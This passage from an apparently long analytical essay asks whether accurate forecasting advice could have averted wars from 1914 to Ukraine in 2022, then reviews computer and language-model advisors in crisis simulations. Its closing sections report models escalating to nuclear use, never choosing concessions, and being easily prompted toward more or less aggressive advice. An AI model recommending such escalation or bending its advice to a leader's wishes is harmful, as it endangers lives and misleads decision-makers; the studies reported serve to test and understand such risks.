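This is more than 40 as long as *b* is below about 0.76. A German leader who thinks Britain has an even chance of fighting will therefore take the gamble, but he won't if he is sure Britain will fight. If he learns that Russia is certain to fight, the gamble is worth only 60 × (1 − *b*), and a one-in-three chance of British entry is enough to deter him.

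Copeland thinks Germany preferred a continental war to a local one. Swapping the values of those two outcomes lowers the limit for *b* only to about 0.69. The result depends much more on whether Germany preferred a world war to a negotiated peace. If a world war is worth 50 to Germany instead of 0, Germany backs Austria-Hungary even when it is certain that Britain will fight.

### If every capital had known that Britain would fight

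If German leaders had known that Britain would fight, they would probably have been more inclined towards peace. Bethmann Hollweg did try to restrain Austria-Hungary once it was clear that Britain would join a wider war, but he acted too late and too feebly, and the generals were urging Vienna on. The scramble of 1 August also suggests that German leaders badly wanted Britain to stay out. If they had given up that hope on 5 July, they might have attached conditions to the blank cheque, and Austria-Hungary could hardly have risked fighting Russia alone.

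The same knowledge could have encouraged leaders in Paris and St Petersburg to stand firm, as Grey feared. Their firmness would have mattered less if Vienna had already drawn back, but it might have ruled out a compromise that gave Austria-Hungary some satisfaction over the murder. Trachtenberg is astonished by how little thought any continental government gave to the terms of a settlement, and advisors could have suggested possible terms.

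In early July, however, nobody could have been certain what Britain would do, because the British had not decided. As late as 29 July, the cabinet concluded that the 1839 treaty did not oblige Britain to defend Belgium by force. An honest advisor would have given a probability and said that it depended heavily on whether Germany invaded Belgium. Berlin might have responded by planning a war that left Belgium alone. In Levy's ranking of German preferences, Germany preferred a continental war without Britain to a negotiated peace, so this advice could have changed the war without preventing it. Britain might still have fought to stop Germany from dominating Europe.

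Historians can be fairly confident that, if Levy's ranking is right, certainty that Britain would intervene would have made Berlin more cautious. The ranking itself is much less certain, because Lieber's evidence suggests that the army already expected British intervention and wanted war anyway.

### If every capital had foreseen 1918

A forecast that the war would last for years is different from a forecast that it would destroy the German, Austro-Hungarian and Russian monarchies.

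An advisor could have forecast a long war from evidence available in 1914, since the American Civil War and more recent wars had shown what entrenched defenders could do. Leaders who hoped for a short war would have lost that hope, and with it much of the supposed advantage of mobilising first. This would have favoured peace, but perhaps not by much, since Moltke pressed for war even though he expected it to be long.

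The second forecast, the one in the crystal ball, would have been far more powerful. Austria-Hungary's leaders went to war to save the empire from decline, and the three emperors were risking their own thrones, so the Harvard scholars were probably right that these leaders would have drawn back. France and Britain would have learned that they would win, which might have made them less willing to compromise, but they would also have learned what they would lose in winning. Most historians could accept this counterfactual with some confidence, whatever they think of Fischer, because it assumes only that the emperors wanted to keep their empires.

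But no advisor could have known this in July 1914, because the result depended on battles that could have gone differently, on revolution in Russia and on the American decision to fight in 1917. At best, an advisor might have warned Wilhelm II that a long war carried, say, a 40% risk of ending his dynasty. He might have taken that risk if he thought the alternative was decline.

A forecast of defeat also depends on the plan. If the advisor had told Moltke that his attack through Belgium and France would fail, he would probably have asked it for a better plan before giving up on war. He could have defended in the west and attacked Russia first. An advisor good enough to foresee the failure might have found a plan with better odds, and then the forecast of defeat in 1918 would no longer have applied.

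### If Germany had known exactly how fast Russia would grow

German leaders expected Russia's army and railways to become much stronger by about 1917, after which they thought Germany could no longer win. On 7 July the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, likewise told his colleagues that they should act before their enemies grew stronger. An accurate forecast of a large Russian build-up would have strengthened this preventive motive or left it unchanged.

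An advisor could have weakened Germany's motive for war only if the Germans were exaggerating the threat from Russia, and they may have exaggerated Russia's hostile intentions more than its strength. Stephen Schuker points out that they had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army. But Jervis thinks their fears were not unreasonable.

The forecast that war was bound to come was more questionable. Suppose peace is worth 70 to Germany, victory 100 and defeat nothing, and that Germany's chance of winning is 60% in 1914 and 30% in 1917. War in 1914 is worth 60. If war in 1917 is certain, waiting is worth only 30, so Germany attacks. If the chance of war in 1917 is 20%, waiting is worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 62, so Germany waits. An advisor could have pointed out that the great powers had settled several dangerous crises in the years before 1914, so it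 was too strong to call war inevitable. But in this example, the advisor would have had to convince Germany that the chance of a later war was below 25%, and the evidence might not have supported an estimate that low.

Accurate figures would have given Russia a reason to back down over Serbia and wait until 1917. But Germany's advisor would have seen that too, and Berlin would have had more reason to demand a concession large enough to break up the Franco-Russian alliance. Bethmann Hollweg already considered breaking up the alliance a good result if war did not come.

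Of the three pieces of knowledge, this one is the most likely to have pushed Berlin towards war. Historians can be fairly sure it would have pushed that way, because Trachtenberg and Copeland agree that Germany's motive was preventive even though they disagree about almost everything else. But historians cannot say how much difference more precise figures would have made, because German leaders were already acting on rough ones.

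The effect would also have depended on what else the advisor reported. Suppose Germany expected its chance of winning to fall by 20 percentage points. Under Powell's condition, that fall justifies a preventive war if war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, but not if it would destroy a fifth. An advisor that reported both Russia's growth and how much a modern war would destroy might have kept Germany at peace, but if the general staff had asked only about Russian railways and regiments, the answers would have given Germany a reason to attack.

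## Later wars blamed on miscalculation

Writers have blamed miscalculation for many wars since 1914. In each of the five below, at least one government held a belief that the war proved wrong. A superhuman advisor could have prevented such a war only if evidence against the belief existed beforehand and the government would have stayed at peace without that belief.

### Japan in 1941

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina. The United States froze Japan's assets and in effect stopped selling it oil, which cut off about 80% of what Japan needed. American officials would restore trade only if Japan left both Indochina and China. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Philippines and British colonies in South-East Asia.

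Japan's leaders knew their long-run odds were bad. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the fleet's commander, had warned the prime minister in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence after that. They also knew that waiting would make the odds worse. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) reports that Japan had 70% of the naval tonnage of the United States in late 1941 and expected to have 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

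Japan's leaders misjudged America's will to fight. Many officers thought the Americans were too soft and divided for a long war. They planned to seize a ring of islands, make each one hard to retake, and wait for the American public to demand a settlement. They hoped for this more than they expected it. According to a paper for a September conference with the emperor, nobody could easily predict how the war would end.

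An advisor could have lowered these hopes without any secret information, since the United States already had a reputation for fighting until its enemies surrendered. But, as Jervis suggested, Japan's leaders might well have attacked anyway. Suppose they valued a settlement that saved the empire at 100 and total defeat at zero. If they valued submission to American terms at 40, they should have attacked only if the chance of such a settlement was above 40%, but if they valued submission at 5, a 10% chance was enough. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, said in September that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, which implies that submission was worth close to nothing. *Planning for War*, an essay on the army's staff officers, likewise concludes that these officers knew they could not win and fought anyway.

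Correcting another mistake would have helped Japan more. Its navy was sure that the United States would fight if Japan attacked only British and Dutch colonies, so it struck the American fleet first. Record thinks Japanese leaders did not see how hard it would have been for President Roosevelt to get Congress to declare war over those colonies. A superb advisor in Tokyo might have recommended leaving American territory alone. Japan would still have been at war with Britain and the Netherlands, but perhaps with better prospects.

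It is also unclear whom an advisor would have had to persuade. *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Kingston's review of Eri Hotta's history of the decision, describes a system so complicated that nobody felt responsible for starting the war.

The Americans misjudged Japan too. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, thought no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. Yet the Americans were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams, and the Japanese were reading some of the most secure American ones. In *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, Moriyama considers the two sides almost evenly matched in codebreaking, which makes 1941 a rough parallel to both sides having equally capable advisors.

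Decoding Japanese messages did the Americans little good. In one decoded telegram, Tokyo turned down Germany's request to join the war against the Soviet Union and complained that Germany had started that war at a bad time for Japan. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, apparently took this as proof of Japanese duplicity. When Prime Minister Konoe proposed a meeting with Roosevelt in August, Stimson saw more proof in a newly decoded policy paper. The paper was more than a month old, and its drafters had filled it with so many compromises that, in Moriyama's view, no reader could have worked out what Japan intended to do.

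An advisor that read each telegram as a whole would have noticed the quarrel between Tokyo and Berlin. Analysis probably had its best chance to help in 1941 at that point, because Japan had not yet decided on war. But a meeting between Japan and the United States would still have had to settle the future of China, on which neither government was willing to give way. Lehmann (2009) argues that the oil embargo was a deliberate part of a long-standing American strategy. If so, better advice about its effects might not have persuaded Washington to lift it.

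### Korea in 1950

Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, needed Stalin's approval to invade the South. Stalin refused in 1949 and agreed in the spring of 1950. In an interview for American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Fear of America*, the historian Kathryn Weathersby says Stalin was extremely worried about war with the United States in 1949 because Germany had come so close to destroying his state in 1941. American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Go-ahead* has her account of a Soviet summary of his talks with Kim in April 1950. Stalin told Kim that the situation had changed, first of all because the Communists had won in China. He also cited the Soviet atomic bomb and reports that the mood in America was against intervening.

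The evidence supported him. The United States had withdrawn its troops from South Korea in 1949, its military chiefs had judged that the country had little strategic value, and Acheson had left it out of his January speech. A spy who copied every secret American war plan would have made Stalin more confident, because the plans did not provide for defending South Korea.

President Truman decided to fight only after North Korea invaded the South. He committed aircraft and ships within days and ground troops by the end of the week. Before June, the United States had no intention of intervening that anyone could have discovered, and even Truman might have predicted his response wrongly.

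An advisor could still have given Stalin a probability that America would intervene. It might have pointed out that governments often react to an open invasion more strongly than they had planned, and that Truman had already taken risks to keep West Berlin supplied. Suppose Stalin valued conquering South Korea at 10 and American intervention at −50. He should then have approved the attack only if the chance of intervention was below one in six. An advisor that raised his estimate from 10% to 30% would have changed his mind without being certain of intervention.

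But Stalin had limited his risk by refusing to send Soviet troops and telling Kim to ask China for help. If this meant that intervention would bring him a loss of only 20, he could accept up to a one-in-three chance of it, and the same advice would not have stopped him. Of the five cases, Korea is still the one where a modest correction to the attacker's estimate seems most likely to have prevented war, because fear of the Americans had already stopped Stalin once.

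In the autumn, American troops routed the North Korean army and followed it across the 38th parallel, the old border between North and South. Weathersby told American RadioWorks that this alarmed the Chinese, and that Stalin, who was still terrified of fighting the Americans, urged China to intervene. On 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had warned through the Indian ambassador that China would fight if American troops crossed the parallel. Officials in Washington mistakenly took this for a bluff, partly because they considered the ambassador too friendly to Beijing. Stalin had dismissed warnings in 1941 for similar reasons.

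Mao hesitated for part of October, so at first an advisor could not have been sure the warning was serious. By early November it could have been much surer, because American and South Korean units had captured Chinese soldiers. General MacArthur nevertheless launched an offensive towards the Chinese border on 24 November, and a huge Chinese force drove his army back. Correct analysis might have persuaded Washington to halt further south. If Mao was mainly afraid for his border, that could have prevented most of the fighting between China and the United States. Some historians think he wanted to drive the Americans out of Korea altogether. If so, a halt would only have left the Americans better placed to meet his attack.

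### The Falklands in 1982

Argentina has long claimed the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants in 1982. On 2 April that year, Argentina's military junta seized them. Britain sent a fleet and recaptured them by mid-June.

Del Ben (2024), in *2 de Abril de 1982*, uses Argentina's official inquiry, the Rattenbach Report, to reconstruct how the junta decided to occupy the Falkland Islands. The junta wanted to force Britain to negotiate about sovereignty after years without progress, and did not expect to start a war. It assumed that Britain would accept the occupation and negotiate, and that the United States would support Argentina or at least stay neutral.

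Britain had given Argentina reasons to think so. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Falkland Islands Review* (1983), known as the Franks Report, lists many of them. Britain had reacted mildly when Argentina set up a post on Southern Thule, another disputed island, in 1976. Britain was still selling arms to Argentina, and had announced that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, the only naval ship it regularly kept in the area.

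The junta could have had better advice but did not ask for it. Argentina's central intelligence body had listed war with Britain as possible in the near future and met five times on the problem. The junta feared leaks, so it told its invasion planners not to consult other parts of the government. An AI advisor might have helped, because a small group can question it without letting more officials into the secret.

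Even so, the advisor could not have told the junta that Britain would certainly fight. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told the Franks committee that she could not threaten to retake the islands until her military chiefs had advised whether it was possible and the cabinet had agreed. According to The Independent's *Thatcher confidential*, the chiefs had warned in a September 1981 memo that Argentina's location and modern forces would put a British task group at a serious disadvantage. An Argentine spy who read that memo would have had good reason to expect Britain to give in.

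British officials also misjudged Argentina. They expected it to escalate in orderly steps, starting with diplomatic pressure and cuts to the islands' services, with nothing serious before the second half of the year. British intelligence had judged in July 1981 that Argentina might act swiftly and without warning if it lost hope in negotiations. Over the next eight months, the intelligence group responsible for Latin America met 18 times without discussing the islands. The committee suspected that analysts had given too much weight to reassuring secret reports and too little to threats in the Argentine press. A superhuman advisor would have read the newspapers and updated the assessment every day.

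A superhuman advisor could not have given the date of the invasion much in advance. The committee believed the junta made its final decision on 31 March or 1 April, while Del Ben dates it to 26 March. Nuclear submarines needed about two weeks to reach the islands and surface ships about three, so even a warning on 26 March would have come too late for either. Sending ships could also have hastened the landing, because the junta thought the operation would become impossible once British warships arrived.

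If the junta had been confident weeks earlier that Britain would fight, it probably would not have invaded that April. A secret Argentine army report called the expectation that Britain would not fight a very serious miscalculation, according to an American official's summary, *Argentine Secret Report Criticizes the Army's Conduct of Falklands War* (Montgomery, 1982). But a very good advisor might have recommended waiting, because Britain was planning to sell the aircraft carrier *Invincible* and cut its surface fleet, and in another year or two it might not have been able to send a task force.

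The junta's behaviour after the landing is another reason for doubt. It had planned to withdraw most of its troops, but according to a note with the Argentine Junta's *Military Committee minutes No.8"M"/82* (1982), it reinforced them instead, apparently after Thatcher announced that the fleet would sail. In the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina's brutal dictatorship dug its own grave with Malvinas 'military adventure'*, the historian Felipe Pigna says the president, Leopoldo Galtieri, decided to stay when he saw the cheering crowds from his balcony. Galtieri may still have thought the British were bluffing, but by then withdrawal could have ended his rule, so he had a personal reason to stay whatever he believed.

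### Iraq in 2003

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, saying that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no significant stocks. Its head, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Saddam had chosen not to keep militarily significant amounts of such weapons after 1991 (PBS, 2004). The group also concluded that he wanted to preserve the ability to rebuild them while he worked to end international sanctions.

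One explanation for the American mistake is that Saddam encouraged it. After his capture he told an FBI interviewer that he had left some doubt about his weapons to deter Iran, and an Iraqi general called this "deterrence by doubt". War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* rejects that explanation, partly based on the regime's captured records. If that is right, Saddam was unable to prove that he had disarmed. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991, it avoided keeping written records, and it had lied to inspectors before, so few people believed it when it told the truth. An advisor who persuaded Saddam that an invasion was coming could have led him to stop bluffing, but the warning would have helped much less if he had no way to prove his claims.

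Spying on Saddam Hussein's government would not have settled whether Iraq had hidden weapons either. Months after the invasion, a number of senior Iraqi officials still thought the country might have them, so an AI system that listened to all their conversations would have picked up their mistaken beliefs.

The best evidence against hidden stockpiles came from United Nations inspectors, who returned to Iraq in late November 2002 and found none in hundreds of visits. Duelfer called Iraq's decision to admit them a key indicator that it had no large stocks. Suppose an analyst had put the chance of hidden stocks at 90%, and the chance that inspectors would find them by March, if they existed, at 70%. When the search found nothing, the analyst's estimate should have fallen to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.10), or 73%. An advisor would have insisted on that correction, though 73% would still have alarmed many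 governments.

People who took part in the decision disagree about how much it depended on the intelligence. Paul Pillar, then the senior American intelligence analyst for the Middle East, wrote in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. President Bush said after Duelfer's report that he still thought the invasion was right. Defenders of the administration reply that most foreign intelligence services also believed Iraq had weapons. Even if Bush did not need the intelligence to make up his own mind, he needed it to convince others, so correct analysis might have lost him the support of Congress or Britain. But the Senate authorised the war by 77 votes to 23 in October 2002, before the inspectors had returned to Iraq and reported their evidence.

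A perfectly informed American government would have known that Saddam had no weapons but planned to rebuild them. It might still have attacked, because it did not trust him to stay disarmed once sanctions ended. This is a commitment problem, and in this case better intelligence would have shown how serious it was.

Saddam also miscalculated, because he expected to avoid defeat without the weapons that he believed had saved him in earlier wars. The Iraqi Perspectives Project, an American military study based on interviews and captured documents, suggests he thought that France and Russia would restrain the Americans, and that if the Americans did attack, they would rely on bombing or stop short of Baghdad. By March 2003 there was plenty of evidence against this, including a large invasion force in Kuwait. An advisor could have told him so, if his officials had dared to let it. He could then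 have accepted Bush's final demand to leave the country, but exile was so dangerous for a dictator with many enemies that he might have preferred to fight even with an accurate forecast.

### Ukraine in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 expecting to take Kyiv quickly and with little resistance. Ukraine's army fought, its president stayed, and within six weeks Russian forces had withdrawn from around the capital.

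American and British intelligence predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine months ahead. Taipei Times (2026), drawing on more than 100 interviews, calls this a spectacular success but adds that both services assumed a swift Russian takeover. American agencies expected Kyiv to fall within a week or two, according to The Intercept (2022), and the CIA was already planning to support Ukrainian guerrillas after a defeat. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* finds that independent experts also grossly overrated Russia's forces, and with remarkable certainty.

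The Americans had no reason to flatter President Putin, yet they also overrated his army, so Moscow's mistake probably can't be blamed only on frightened officials who told him what he wanted to hear. Some of the evidence was hard to get. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, told CNN that the poor state of Russian logistics had been a surprise. Ukrainian resolve was even harder to judge, and Volodymyr Zelenskyy himself may not have known how he would respond until Russia invaded. In a private briefing before the invasion, described in PBS's *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (2022), officials were asked whether he would turn out like Winston Churchill or like Ashraf Ghani, the Afghan president who had fled Kabul the year before.

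However, an advisor in Moscow could have used a simple calculation, without any secrets, to expose a poor assumption behind the invasion. The United States estimated that Russia had gathered at most 190,000 personnel to invade a country of about 40 million people. That is fewer than 5 for every 1,000 inhabitants, while a common rule of thumb for controlling a hostile population is 20 for every 1,000, or 800,000 in all. The force was big enough only if most Ukrainians accepted the occupation, and they had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014.

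Such a correction would probably have prevented the march on Kyiv, but it might not have prevented a smaller war in the east. Putin published a long essay in 2021 arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and he objected to Ukraine's growing military ties with the West. He also kept fighting after the attack on Kyiv had failed and the mistake was obvious. But stopping a war is harder for a leader than not starting one, so his persistence does not prove that he would have attacked with a correct forecast.

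Correct analysis in Washington might also have helped. If American officials had expected Ukraine to hold out, they would have had more reason to send it heavy weapons before the invasion and to warn Putin that he would face a long war. They publicly exposed his plans, but this did not stop him from invading.

Ukraine also complicates the lesson of Korea about undecided leaders. The Intercept (2022) reported an American assessment that Putin had made his final decision almost at the last minute. The agencies had therefore predicted the invasion before he had fully decided on it. They could do this because he had spent months making observable preparations, including troops, supplies and field hospitals, whereas Truman had made no preparations for a war in Korea.

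### Rivals who were expected to know better

In three of these wars, a government did not expect an attack because it thought attacking would be foolish. Acheson reasoned this way about Japan. According to MercoPress (2012), Thatcher told the Franks committee that she never expected Argentina to invade because it was "such a stupid thing to do". In 2022 France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, said French intelligence had doubted the American warnings because conquering Ukraine would have had a monstrous cost.

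The French predicted the course of the war in Ukraine more accurately than the Americans did, but were less accurate about whether it would happen. Their forecast of Putin's decision wrongly assumed that he was well informed. An advisor should avoid this error by forecasting what the rival believes separately from what is true.

If both sides have excellent advisors, a government can more safely assume that its rival understands its own chances. But the rival's leader may ignore the advice, so a government that relied on this assumption could be as surprised as Thatcher was when Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982.

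### The five wars compared

The table gives rough judgements of how much each source of error or conflict contributed and, in the last column, whether correct advice to the attacker would have prevented war. Historians would dispute several entries, especially those on leaders' interests.

| War | Poor reasoning | Hidden information | Undecided intentions | Commitment problem | Leader's interests | Peace with correct advice? |
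|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Some | Little | Some | Large | Some | Probably not |
| Korea, 1950 | Some | Little | Large | Little | Little | Quite possibly, though nobody could have been certain of American intervention |
| Falklands, 1982 | Large | Little | Large | Little | Large | Probably in April 1982, but perhaps not later |
| Iraq, 2003 | Some | Large | Little | Large | Disputed | Doubtful |
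| Ukraine, 2022 | Large | Some | Some | Some | Disputed | Probably no march on Kyiv, but perhaps a smaller war |

Poor reasoning, the error an advisor could best correct, contributed to all five wars but was not the only cause of any of them. In Korea and the Falklands, the attacker most needed to know what a foreign government would do, which that government had not yet decided, so an advisor could have given only a probability. It is still hard to establish how much risk Stalin and Galtieri were willing to take.

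### Why lists of such wars mislead

These five wars are not a fair sample, because people chose them as examples of miscalculation. Jervis's caution about studying only conflicts would apply even to a complete list of wars. Suppose governments seriously misjudge each other in 70 of 100 crises, and a fifth of crises lead to war whether or not they do. Then 14 of the 20 wars will follow a serious misjudgement. A historian who studies only the wars will blame misjudgement for most of them, although it did not make war more likely.

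Wars that good judgement prevented are also missing from the list. In November 1977 British intelligence saw a high risk that Argentina would use force if negotiations failed, and Britain secretly sent two frigates and a nuclear submarine to the South Atlantic. Argentina did not attack, but the ships cannot have deterred it because the Argentines did not know about them. The negotiations did not break down, and nobody can say what would have happened if they had. If historians cannot identify a prevented war even when the files are open, they must be missing others, which makes good advice look less useful than it is.

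People are also more likely to call a decision a miscalculation if it ends in defeat. Argentina occupied Southern Thule in 1976 and invaded the Falklands in 1982 on the same assumption, that Britain would not fight over remote islands. Britain did not fight in 1976, so hardly anyone calls that occupation a miscalculation. If Argentine aircraft had sunk a British carrier in 1982, an inquiry in London might have called sending the task force a reckless mistake and quoted the military chiefs' warning from September 1981 as proof.

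The available records have a similar bias. Historians can read millions of pages from Saddam's government because it fell, and the junta's minutes because it lost power after its defeat. Winners and surviving governments release much less, so the best-documented errors tend to be those of the losers. The Franks committee tried to avoid hindsight by asking what was reasonable given the information available at the time. It concluded that nobody could judge whether Argentina would have held back if Britain had acted differently.

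## How AI systems have performed as crisis advisors

Governments used computers to judge the risk of war long before chatbots existed. The best-known attempt, by the Soviet Union, seems to have increased its users' fears.

### Operation RYAN and Able Archer

In the 1970s the Soviet KGB built a computer model to help warn of a Western nuclear attack. The fullest public account is in a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015.

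According to that review, the model combined about 40,000 weighted military, economic and political facts into a single score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The claim that Moscow would attack first within weeks of a score below 40 comes from a single informant.

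The KGB computer's score for the balance of power may have been about right, since the Soviet economy was falling behind. But relative power does not show whether the stronger side plans to attack. The KGB assumed that the West was more likely to attack a weaker Soviet Union, and the computer turned that assumption into a number. Even an accurate measure of the balance could have caused the same alarm, or strengthened the case for a preventive war.

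In May 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack and ordered them to look for evidence, in an effort called Operation RYAN. Officers in London had to count lit windows at the Ministry of Defence at night and watch for unusual contacts with church leaders and bankers. The KGB also told them to monitor the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid.

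Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and their reports alarmed Moscow further.

By late 1984 the list had grown to almost 300 signs. If each had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary week, about 15 would appear each week on average, even if nobody was planning an attack. Officers who reported only those 15, and not the signs that were absent, would have made an ordinary week look threatening.

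In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Tension was already high. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet targets within minutes. During the exercise Moscow wrongly told its officers abroad that American bases had gone on alert. Soviet commanders also put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher readiness. Leonard Perroots, an American general in West Germany, learned of this activity but advised against raising the alert level of Western forces in response.

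Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". A 1984 American intelligence estimate had found that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise and that later writers had exaggerated the scare. Even if war was never close, Gordievsky's account shows how a warning system can produce the evidence it was built to detect.

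### Models as leaders in simulated crises

The AI systems that governments now consult are mostly large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing. Researchers have tested them mainly by having them play national leaders in invented crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, is an early study now mostly of historical interest. It tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each game, a single model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that all the models escalated at first and none calmed the crisis over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base, the only model without further training based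 on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games with a total of 329 turns.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game randomly replaced some nuclear-level moves with more drastic ones, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

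Tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and in 76% at least one side threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases were accidents that followed less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. When one side made a nuclear-level move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

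### How well the models predicted each other

Payne gave each option a score, which the models did not see. Complete surrender scored −95, the first use of tactical nuclear weapons 450, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. He could then measure how far each forecast was from what the rival did.

| Model | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
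| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

These results are fairly good, given that the rival chose its moves in secret. But one bad underestimate can decide a crisis. The games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model has an 8% chance of a serious underestimate on each turn, and the errors are independent, it will make at least one such error in about three-quarters of games.

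Some of the worst errors came near the end of games with a deadline. In one game GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened, and Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a broad nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. In another, Gemini noted that its rival's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast only another threat. In 1941 the Soviet intelligence chief Golikov similarly described the German plan of attack and then dismissed it.

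GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether there was a deadline. It lost all four of its games against the other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not fully explain the change. Still, a government that tested such a model only in unhurried crises could be badly surprised by its advice in an urgent one.

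Each model also played one game against a copy of itself, which is the closest these experiments come to symmetric advisors. Two copies of Claude made nuclear-level moves by the fourth turn, and one won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Payne found that each copy of Claude rated the other's threats as highly credible, yet both escalated. These were single games in different scenarios, but they show that evenly matched players can still escalate.

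### Whether the models or the games caused the escalation

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that it is unsurprising that models escalate, given the texts they learn from. Nuclear strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing them. Officials are more likely to admit their doubts in private conversations that models cannot learn from.

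If this is right, a model trained on the public record may overestimate how ready a rival is to use nuclear weapons. Advisors to two rival governments could easily make the same error.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, though they sometimes demonstrated nuclear weapons. Giving Red new tactical nuclear weapons did not lead to war either. But when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

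League and Dawson suggest that the escalation may come from the game's objectives rather than from the models, but they ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since players could write their own moves and set their own goals. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered.

The rules of Payne's game support their suggestion. On each turn, the side that chose the more drastic action generally gained territory, and territory decided who won. In one scenario, the models read in their briefing that the rival might launch a nuclear attack within hours and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. A model that escalated after this briefing may have interpreted its instructions correctly.

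Payne's game also leaves out settlements that both sides prefer to war, which are central to the bargaining model. One side could gain territory only if the other lost it, so the two sides could not both win by settling. The finding that models never made concessions therefore does not show that an AI advisor would miss such a settlement in a real crisis.

Objectives cannot explain everything, though, because two copies of GPT-5.2 had territory to defend and still showed restraint. The training text may provide the strategies, and the objectives may determine when a model uses them. League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying the goals and the types of move separately. That would distinguish between the explanations better than more games of the same kind.

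### Making a model more cautious

Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario from the 2024 study with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate readily. They scored each action from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for nuclear escalation and ran ten simulations for each version.

| Version | Average score per country |
|---|---|
| Original instructions and settings | 6.37 |
| Model first considers how to balance its goals and risks | 4.61 |
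| Model chooses its words much less randomly | 3.33 |
| Model first considers how to de-escalate | 2.76 |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%. Asking the model to think about de-escalation worked much better and eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of these models in national security are premature.

These experiments show that a user can easily change how aggressive a model's choices are, but not that the less aggressive choices were better. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. If fewer than fifty extra words can make a model more cautious, a minister who wants support for an attack can probably make it more aggressive just as easily.

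### Different advice for different countries

CSIS, the research institute that ran the games with the fictional rival Purple, has also tested models directly. Its *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* describes a test with 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. The technical paper on the test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more than the other models tested.

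All the models were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. But they also tended to recommend cooperation, especially to the United States and Britain.

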